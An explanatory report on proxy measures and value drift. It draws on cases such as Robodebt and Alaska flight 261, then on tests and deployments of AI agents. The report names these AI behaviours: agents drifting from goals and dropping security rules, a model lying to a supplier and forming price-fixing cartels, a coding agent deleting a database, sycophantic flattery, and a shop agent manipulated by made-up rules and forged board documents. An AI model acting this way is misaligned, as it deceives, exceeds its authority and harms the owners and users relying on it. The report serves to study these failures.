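The second case involved no malfunction. US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs, then give them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. According to slides about the study from the US health insurer SCAN Health Plan, this product covered about 70 million patients a year, and the whole market an estimated 150 to 200 million.

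The software gives each patient a risk score, and health systems offer the help to those with the highest scores. The score predicts what a patient's care will cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. Cost and need often go together, since sicker people tend to need more treatment. But access to care is unequal in the United States, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

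Suppose two patients have the same heart disease and diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, and their care costs $7,000. Software that ranks patients' need by predicted cost will rank the first patient as needier, even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem by comparing the scores with patients' health, using measures such as the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, but the two groups would have been about equally ill if the score had measured need. Comparing the scores with later spending would not have revealed the problem, because the software predicted costs accurately.

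*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that if equally sick patients had an equal chance of extra help, the Black share of patients who receive it would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. To achieve this, the developers would have to make the software predict illness instead of cost, because predicting cost more accurately would not remove the disparity. The 46.5% was not measured at a hospital that had made this change.

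A patient with too low a score could not have known it. A doctor might not have known either, since the disparity shows only when someone compares many patients with the same score. The refund clerk who reads claims one at a time has the same difficulty noticing a change in the refusal rate. But the researchers needed a measure of health that was separate from cost, not evidence of a change over time. With that measure, they could have found the disparity as easily in the software's first year as later.

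The gap between cost and need is fixed. It existed when the developers chose cost as the target, and the explanation does not require it to grow. The harm adds up as the software ranks more patients.

### Robodebt

In the third case, many people did notice the error. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to identify welfare recipients who supposedly owed it money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, traced the scheme to a proposal by the Department of Human Services. The Minister for Social Services put the proposal forward as a budget measure in 2015 to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

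The process relied heavily on income averaging. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights while correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

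Averaging income works only for people with steady earnings. People without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have them, as someone who wrote a report for the Royal Commission explained in The Conversation. Assuming steady earnings is particularly wrong for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), an average of about A$2,000 each. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

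The scheme was a budget measure meant to bring in money, and by that standard a false debt that somebody paid counted as much as a real one. Money recovered was therefore a poor proxy for overpayments corrected, just as cost per case is a poor proxy for handling refunds soundly.

Objections reached official bodies while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes several inquiries by oversight agencies and many cases in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled against averaging. A ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the scheme continued for everyone else. Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface to the Royal Commission's report, which appears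 in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Better monitoring would therefore not have been enough. The people who recognised the error had no power to stop the scheme, and those in charge did not act on the findings. The scheme ended only after it reached the courts. A court ruled it unlawful in 2019, and victims and the law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action the same year.

Repairing the harm has taken longer than the scheme lasted. A settlement in 2020 covered more than $720 million in unlawfully claimed debts, $400 million in unlawful demands and $112 million in compensation, according to TRT World. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that this settlement had not accounted for, and the plaintiffs appealed. On 23 June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt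 victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This brought the total cost to the government to more than $2.4 billion.

After the approval, the government was still preparing laws to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The class action's funder also went to an appeals court over the payout, as Caulfield reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

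Robodebt was also a fixed gap, because income averaging was wrong in the same way in 2019 as in 2015. But the scheme began as a pilot and expanded in later budgets, so total weekly harm could grow while the rule stayed the same. Someone who looked only at total harm might mistake that growth for value drift.

This classification assumes that the government really wanted to recover genuine overpayments, as it said. If the people in charge cared mainly about savings, the scheme served their purpose until the courts intervened. The problem would then have been a conflict between the government's aim and the law, and a system that followed that aim more faithfully would not have resolved it.

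### What the three cases have in common

| | Royal Majesty | Health-cost algorithm | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated function | Steering along a planned route | Ranking patients for extra help | Calculating welfare debts |
| Misleading measure | Position from the faulty GPS data | Accuracy of predicted costs | Money recovered |
| Growth of the departure | About half a mile an hour | Harm added up as the software ranked more patients | Harm added up as the scheme expanded |
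| Duration | About 33.5 hours | As long as cost remained the target | July 2015 to November 2019 |
| Who noticed | Lookouts saw signs, but no officer acted | Outside researchers | People affected, legal services, tribunal members |
| What exposed or ended it | The grounding | The researchers' study | A court ruling |
| Recovery | Two weeks; US$7 million in damage and lost revenue | Requires a new target, such as illness | Over six years so far; more than A$2.4 billion |
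| Type | Silent fault | Fixed gap | Fixed gap |

In all three cases, evidence that could have exposed the problem was available from a source other than the misleading measure. On the ship, an officer only had to read the other receiver properly. In the health systems, someone had to compare scores with illness across many patients. In Australia, people had already made the equivalent check, but the government did not respond. Audits could have supplied the first two checks, but an audit of Robodebt would have needed enough authority to stop the scheme.

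The ship and Robodebt also illustrate the two kinds of recovery. The ship's owner knew what to do after the grounding, and the work was finished when the ship sailed again. When Robodebt ended, the government still had to correct hundreds of thousands of past decisions, and arguments over what it owed continued for years.

The two fixed gaps are weak evidence about how people respond to value drift. Both systems had the wrong target from the start, so a thorough check on the first day could have found the problem. A drifting system might pass that check and earn trust that it later stops deserving. But its staff could compare it with its earlier, better behavior, if they remember that behavior or kept a record. Users of the health software had no such comparison, because its scores had never matched need. Drift could therefore be harder or easier to detect than these gaps were.

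The cases also don't show whether more automation made the harm worse, because none of them compares the same function at two degrees of automation.

### How accident researchers explain drift

Accident researchers have described something closer to value drift, but mainly in organizations run by people. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explains how small, reasonable decisions can accumulate and move an organization toward an accident. He pictures daily work inside three boundaries, beyond which the business fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe.

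People have some freedom to vary how they work within these boundaries, and they keep trying small changes. Managers push for lower costs, while workers try to save effort. These pressures move the work away from the boundaries of financial failure and overwork, and so toward the boundary of safety. Safety campaigns can counter these pressures, but in Rasmussen's view only as long as the organization keeps them up.

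People have less reason to turn back because they can't see the last boundary. A well-designed system has several layers of protection, so when one lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on the shortcuts people in other departments have taken. Rasmussen applies this to the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where people in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save money and few of them could have seen how their decisions combined.

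The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. She explains that when a small departure from a standard does no apparent harm, the people involved come to treat it as acceptable, and the next departure starts from there. Drawing on her work, Dekker stresses in *Why we need new accident models* that harm can result even when everybody follows the rules, because the rules themselves have changed.

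Dekker calls this process "drift into failure". His main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a mechanism in its tail failed. The mechanism raised and lowered the horizontal part of the tail by turning a large screw inside a nut. Without enough grease, the thread of the nut wore away. The airline was supposed to lubricate the mechanism regularly and measure the wear, but the intervals between these jobs grew:

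| Period | Flight hours between lubrications | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early recommendation | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | About 9,550 |

According to Dekker, each extension made sense to the people who approved it, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. An extension saved time and money immediately, but its effect on safety was hard to measure. Nobody required mechanics to record the wear they measured, so the airline had no figures that might have revealed a trend. In 1997, a check found wear exactly at the permitted limit. After a second check found less wear, the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the parts.

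Reporting systems could not easily reveal the change either. Before 1985, missing a wear check after 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 the schedule allowed almost four times as long between checks. Staff who reported every departure from the current schedule would not have reported that the schedule itself was changing.

The maintenance programme resembles a case of value drift. It kept following its own rules, but those rules gave more weight to keeping aircraft in service and left less margin for safety. However, committees, engineers and regulators made the changes, and no automated system was optimizing a proxy. The case is therefore evidence that such a shift can happen slowly inside an organization designed to prevent it, but only indirect evidence about what happens when software makes the decisions.

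Gradual change may not fully explain the crash, either. Dekker writes that extending the intervals between wear checks broke no rules, but he also reports that the recovered mechanism showed no evidence of adequate lubrication at the previous interval. It might therefore have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. If so, missed or inadequate lubrication contributed to the crash along with the longer schedule.

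### The problem of hindsight

These accounts start with an accident and work backwards. An investigator who knows that a tail mechanism failed will look for decisions that weakened its maintenance, and will see each one as a step towards the crash. But companies often relax a standard because experience suggests it was too strict, and many of those companies may never have an accident as a result.

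Suppose 100 airlines extend a maintenance interval in the same way, and one has a crash. Investigators will find gradual drift at that airline, but they would have found it at the other 99 too if they had looked. That airline's history may be accurate and still be a poor guide to how often such changes lead to disaster.

Dekker argues that decisions which look reckless in hindsight seemed ordinary at the time, and that people inside the organization could not easily connect them to the risk. But he also writes that all open systems continually drift within their safety limits. If so, drift alone cannot distinguish the organizations that will have accidents from those that will not. Rasmussen's account has a similar problem, because the boundary of safety may become clear only after an accident.

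The case is still useful despite this objection, because the maintenance intervals changed before the crash. Hindsight affects the judgment that the trend was dangerous, but it did not create the trend. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* also reports that a computer simulation of an organization under pressure to improve its performance reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. This gives the mechanism some support by showing that his explanation is coherent, but a simulation built on his ideas cannot establish how common such drift is in real organizations.

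To find that out, researchers would have to start following many organizations before anyone knew which would have accidents, and record how their standards changed and what resulted. Without such studies, the claim by Barrett and colleagues that drift is well documented in safety-conscious industries calls for some caution. The accident literature contains detailed examples and a plausible mechanism, but it does not show how likely a company using AI is to follow the same path.

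The selection of cases can also hide drift. Accident investigators study gradual changes that ended in a crash, a capsizing or another obvious accident. A refund system that refuses more valid claims each month may never cause one. The published cases could therefore exaggerate how often drift ends in disaster and miss much of the drift that causes harm without a disaster.

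## Controlled tests of AI agents on long tasks

Researchers who test AI agents can avoid the problem of hindsight because they set the goal in advance and record every decision. This lets them see whether an agent departs from its goal gradually, suddenly or not at all.

A useful test should also show why the agent departed from its intended behavior. The agent may have become less competent, changed its aim, or lost an instruction. For example, the retailer's agent might refuse a valid claim because it has lost a rule that small claims need no photograph.

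### A fund manager under pressure

In the most direct test of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage an imaginary investment firm's share portfolio. The agent's instructions set one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell shares. The researchers sorted the shares into two groups, so that any purchase served one goal at the expense of the other.

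During the run, the agent also received messages that favoured the other goal. An agent told to cut emissions might read that rival funds were earning more, or get an email from investors who wanted better returns. No message contained an instruction to change its goal. Once the agent had started to drift, it received news articles that praised the fund's strategy.

Drift by action measures how much less of its available money the agent invests in line with its goal under pressure than without it. If the agent invests 80% of its money correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Drift by inaction applies when the agent should sell shares it already holds. It measures the fraction of the final portfolio still in the wrong group, again compared with the run without pressure. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged them over 20 runs.

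The tests covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted within 30 quarters. Their scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make a profit. The two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the only goal and that the agent should ignore the other one.

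A harder version of the test more closely resembled how a proxy can replace the goal it stands for. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund met a target, such as a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, and drifted only slightly by inaction. In general, agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

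Longer periods with the temporary goal produced more drift, but length was not the main reason. When Arike and colleagues replaced that period with an equally long but meaningless message, most drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, a long record of refusals could make the retailer's agent more likely to refuse the next claim, regardless of the policy.

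The action score is cumulative, so it is a poor guide to whether an agent changed gradually. Suppose an agent with an equal budget every quarter invests correctly for 15 quarters and then puts everything into the wrong shares. Its score is 0 after 15 quarters, 0.25 after 20 and 0.5 after 30, which is a slow rise even though the agent changed completely in one quarter.

### Newer models and inherited drift

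*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025 and scored the portfolio as it stood in each quarter, which avoids this problem. Over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal, only GPT-4o mini, carried over from the earlier test, drifted noticeably. The instructions were even more explicit than the strict version from 2025, so the result does not show how the newer models would behave if the goal were simply stated.

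The newer models did less well when they took over from a weaker one. GPT-4o mini drifted while managing the fund for 30 quarters, and another model then continued for ten more with the same instructions and the full history. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, generally moved further from the goal after the handover. Models that reason at length before they answer were more resistant, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

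If a company discovers drift and replaces the model, but gives the new model the old one's record of decisions, the new model may continue the drift. The company might meanwhile assume that it has solved the problem.

In another handover, after a temporary goal had lasted 32 quarters, most models recognized the current goal and spent new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares. If an agent inherits 40 quarters' worth of the wrong shares and buys only the right ones for ten quarters without selling anything, 80% of its portfolio is still wrong, assuming equal quarterly budgets and steady prices. Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as drift because the instructions required the agent to use the whole portfolio. It also resembles an incomplete recovery, as if the retailer's agent handled new claims properly but never reopened last year's refusals.

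In another test, the researchers rewrote the instructions after 15 quarters, telling an agent that had been maximizing profit to minimize emissions instead. In almost every run, the agent followed either the new goal or the old one completely. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. If the retailer's owners changed their policy and the agent ignored the change, the gap between their goal and the agent's would appear all at once and then stay the same size.

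In a second setting, a simulated emergency room, the agents were told to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones, while messages and deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions for 45 steps, and nearly all of them recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers think inherited drift may have been weaker here because the task was simpler. A low drift score here means the agent kept obeying an instruction that many people would find objectionable.

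The 2025 finding that every tested model drifts under pressure no longer holds for newer models with explicit instructions. But many of them still copy the behaviour in their history, and they tend to leave old decisions in place.

### Coding agents that break a standing rule

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found departures that grew over time in a more ordinary job. The agents wrote code in response to 12 requests while following a standing rule. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, but the existing code contained comments in favor of the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke this rule.

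GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to abandon rules that conflicted with security or privacy than rules that protected either. In one experiment, Grok drifted the other way and began passing on personal data it was supposed to anonymize.

The curve for GPT-5 mini rises gradually, but it is an average of ten runs, and each request had only two possible outcomes. The average would rise just as smoothly if every agent kept the rule for a while and then dropped it for good, at a different request in each run.

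The function that an organization's agents perform together could drift slowly even if each agent changes suddenly. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 agents and 20 more of them abruptly change their standard each week. The company's refusal rate would then rise gradually for most of a year.

These tests cover only part of the retailer's problem, because the models do not change during a run. The retailer's monthly tuning could shift the system's standard even if no agent drifted during a conversation. The handover experiments come closest to testing the effect of this tuning, since they pass one model's behaviour on to another.

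### Simulated businesses that collapse

Business simulations run for much longer. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine, and charged them $2 a day. The agents had to order stock by email, set prices and instruct a helper program to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person did the same task for comparison.

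| Manager | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Still selling at the end, on day 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

Sonnet did far better than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Many of the failures began with the same small mistake, in which the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. A person could have waited a few hours, but one Sonnet run announced that the business had closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report the fee to the FBI as a crime.

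A Haiku run went wrong more slowly, with the agent's conduct getting steadily worse after a sudden initial mistake. The agent checked its stock too early, accused a supplier of failing to deliver, and then wrote to him every day. It first gave him 30 days' notice of legal action, then kept shortening the deadline until it reached one second.

Activity also faded quietly in some runs. The best run by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, included periods when the agent only waited for the next day. Average activity fell over time for all the models, but Backlund and Petersson attribute much of the decline in the two best models to fewer runs still going. As in the coding experiment, the average would decline smoothly even if each run stopped abruptly.

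Full memory alone does not explain why the agents stopped selling. They could see only the most recent part of their history, but Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. Across nine models, the day memory filled up correlated only weakly with the day sales stopped (0.17).

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, uses these results to argue that performance doesn't decline smoothly. It reports that failures cluster at particular stages and that runs tend to be bimodal, ending either fine or catastrophically derailed. According to the survey, real agents don't fit the simplest model of failure well. In that model, an agent has the same small chance of a ruinous mistake at every step. If the chance is one in 1,000, about 14% of agents get through 2,000 steps without one.

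The bimodal outcomes alone do not contradict the simple model, which also predicts that each run either survives or fails. The evidence for them comes largely from the 2025 vending experiment, which tested old models with five runs each. The outcomes also concern competence, which Chen and colleagues treat separately from goal drift. The survey is therefore a good reason not to assume that agents decline gradually, but it is weaker evidence about how their aims change.

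A collapse in sales is also more like a discrete breakdown than value drift, since an owner who checked the accounts would soon notice it. There may even be some warning, since the survey describes a study of coding agents in which runs showed measurable signs of strain before they failed.

### Higher scores and rougher tactics

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending test, has since made it harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. An agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with $11,181.87. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times as much.

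An average final balance can't show how an agent failed, or whether it failed at all. The average is $11,200 whether all five runs end with $11,200 or four end with $14,000 and one ends with nothing. According to *AutoVend* (2026), newer simulations of online shops and supermarkets also score agents mainly by their accumulated economic results. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that language models play the suppliers in the vending tests, so the same agent can get different replies in different runs, and some of the variation in results may be luck.

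Money is also a proxy for a well-run business, and some agents have pursued it in ways an owner might not want. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, had largely given up such deception but made less money, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A higher score may therefore be partly due to deception or collusion.

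Similar behaviour appeared in July 2026, when three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000.

If the owner also wanted honest dealing, the gap between the score and the owner's goals was there from the first day and stayed the same. To find value drift, researchers would have to check whether the agents lied or colluded more often as the year went on. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* recommends reporting goal drift directly instead of inferring it from task success, which would help here.

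### Separating the causes of a departure

The tests differ in how well they distinguish an agent that can't do its job from one that has lost an instruction or adopted another aim.

| Test | Lost competence | Lost instruction | Changed aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Partly: buying the wrong shares takes as much skill as buying the right ones | Partly: agents can be asked to state their goal | Yes, between two known goals |
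| Coding | Partly: a second model looks for deliberate violations | No | Yes, between two known values |
| Original Vending-Bench | Yes, from the agent's messages | Partly, from the same messages | No |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Not from the score | Not from the score | Only if someone also reads the messages |

In the trading test, Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end which goal it was following. GPT-4o mini named a goal that conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of the hardest runs, so its purchases were probably not just mistakes in pursuing the right goal. But its answer doesn't establish whether it had lost track of the instructions or had come to give them less weight. The newer models that named the right goal but still kept the wrong shares had not forgotten it, although some may have misunderstood what it required.

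In the coding experiments, GPT-5 mini and Grok broke one rule more often as the work went on, even without comments urging them to. A second model, used to detect deliberate violations, did not confirm this trend, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents were making mistakes. If so, anyone who only counted broken rules would have mistaken those errors for a change of aim.

Agents can also lose an instruction entirely. When an agent's history becomes too long, its software may replace it with a summary. Chen and colleagues describe research in which such summaries dropped safety rules, because rules that have not come up for a while seem irrelevant to the task. The retailer's rule about photographs could disappear this way between claims. Restoring the rule would fix this, but would not help with an agent that still had the rule and gave more weight to cost.

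The trading, coding and original vending experiments had no human overseer. When a vending agent stopped using its tools, it received only an automatic message telling it to continue. The Sonnet agent that had declared its business dead kept receiving this message for hundreds of turns. An owner would surely have stepped in, but these experiments can't show how long an owner would take to notice that a competent agent had a slightly wrong aim, or how well the owner would then recover.

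Researchers could add an overseer to the trading test fairly easily. The agent would slowly shift from cutting emissions to making money. Some participants would approve each trade, while others would see only a quarterly profit report. The researchers could then compare how long each group took to notice the shift and how much of the portfolio they corrected.

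## Records of AI systems in use

The trading and coding simulations had no supervisor, but deployed AI systems usually have users, customers or managers who might notice a departure. Some of what these people notice ends up in incident databases, company reports and usage logs. These records can show who noticed a real departure and what they did about it, but they are a poor guide to how often drift happens.

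### Counting drift in public incident reports

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents in which an AI agent failed the people who used or encountered it. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched these for known agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Then they read the linked news reports and discarded cases that involved no agent, no actual harm, or no failure between the agent and a person.

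The search missed some relevant cases. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out, 23 qualified. At that rate, the two databases contain nearly 230 more such incidents.

Two of the researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to several types. They also coded the agent's autonomy, which was low if the user took part in each step and high if the agent made decisions and acted on them while the user only delegated, approved or watched.

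One type is "accumulated behavioral drift", in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its intended role, or from what the user currently wants, over repeated interaction. Of its 56 incidents, 43 were at low autonomy and 13 at high autonomy. Low-autonomy cases make up 65% of the whole collection but 77% of the drift cases, so more autonomous agents might seem to drift less.

Wang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because their counts include only reported cases. To calculate a rate, they would need to know how many agents were in use at each level of autonomy, for how long, and what share of the drift people noticed and reported. Suppose 430 low-autonomy systems and 1,300 high-autonomy systems drifted, and the public heard about one in 10 of the first group and one in 100 of the second. The databases would then contain 43 low-autonomy cases and 13 high-autonomy cases, even though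 about three times as many high-autonomy systems had drifted.

Drift that takes longer to detect is also reported less often. If more automation makes drift harder to notice, highly automated systems will look safer in the databases than they are. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so people have had less time to notice slow drift.

The category is also broader than value drift. It includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users steered into racist abuse within 16 hours of its release in 2016, and a complaint that ChatGPT had begun to call people by first names they had never given it. Anyone who read Tay's posts could see that something was wrong, but slow drift is rarely that easy to see.

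Another type covers failures that people could see but had no time to stop. Of its 60 incidents, 54 occurred at high autonomy, including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. This result fits the lumberjack account better. People are also more likely to report a deleted database than slow drift. But the result partly follows from how the incidents were classified, since a user who takes part in every step usually has a chance to stop the next one.

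### A shop that lost money through small concessions

Wang and colleagues use a vending business run by Anthropic's model Claude as their example of goal drift at high autonomy. Anthropic first tried the idea in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, the company behind the vending simulations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop there for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, through Slack.

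Customers persuaded the agent to give them many discount codes, and it let other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away. Most of these concessions would look normal in a real shop. But the agent offered employees 25% off even though, as one of them pointed out, employees were 99% of its customers. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.50, that discount turns a profit of 50 cents into a loss of 12.5 cents.

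Someone looking at one such sale might think the shop was treating a regular customer well. The problem showed in the accounts, where the shop's net value fell over time. The decline was uneven, and the steepest drop came when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes, which were a fad among the staff, and priced them below cost.

The employee who questioned the discount was right, and the agent agreed. It announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. The customers had no authority over the shop, and they gained from its mistakes. The imaginary retailer's customers, by contrast, lose money when its system drifts, so they have a reason to complain.

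Staff reacted faster when the agent claimed, on 1 April 2025, that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. They challenged the claim at once, and the agent soon returned to normal, although Anthropic does not know exactly what started the episode or how it ended. Staff could tell from a single message that something was wrong, whereas the problem with the discounts is visible only when someone adds them up.

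The shop's aim probably didn't change much during the month. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, it was too willing from the first day, and the losses came from a fixed flaw that customers learned to exploit. Incompetence also caused some losses. For example, the agent ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that it could have bought for $15, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

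Anthropic changed many things at once for the next phase. According to its second *Project Vend* report (2025), Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss then largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO" to keep the first one focused on profit. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the CEO agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the full price of the sale. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. An owner who tracked only discounts would have thought the agents had stopped being too generous.

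Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its CEO, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. The employees had also grown tired of asking for deals. Because so many things changed at once, the accounts can't show which change brought the agent back toward its goal.

### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, the agent moved to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters had agreed to test it. According to the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished, the agent had a handful of users at first and kept strictly to its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the conversation. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent before it declared a day when everything was free. Another cited a company rule he had made up, and the agent cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and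 some wine, and by then it had lost more than $1,000.

After a week, Anthropic installed the newer version with its CEO agent. It refused discounts for a while, until a journalist produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the CEO's powers and all profit-making. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

Wang and colleagues describe this as an agent that gradually moved away from its profit goal over three weeks. The newspaper's account reads more like two quick collapses, each after a period of good behaviour. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, may have filled up and made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goal. A gradual build-up of text could then have caused a sudden change, but nobody tested this explanation.

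The trial also provides little evidence about detection delay, because the people who noticed the losses were deliberately causing them. It provides more evidence about recovery. Replacing the agent let the business start over, but the same customers kept up the same pressure, and the new version gave in too.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clearer case of a proxy changing a system's behaviour. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

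OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score each answer for qualities such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was useful because a thumbs-down often means that an answer was bad, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

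OpenAI found no general problem in its standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

The user trial had the same weakness as a control chart that tracks cost per case. It measured whether people liked the answers, which the new training was partly meant to increase, so more flattery could improve the result. The testers' judgment was a more independent check, but their warning was easier to overrule because they had noticed a change and couldn't say exactly what it was.

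OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model gave uncritical praise, even for delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted less than a week.

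### Why versions help and memories do not

Several things made the GPT-4o problem easy to notice. Everyone received the new model within two days, so many people saw the same change and could compare it with what they remembered from the week before. OpenAI knew when the change had happened and what had gone into it. It also still had the earlier version, so it could undo most of the damage to the model before it fully understood the cause. (It could not undo the advice that people had already received.)

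Recovery was much like recovery from a breakdown, because the pursuit of a proxy could be dated to the release.

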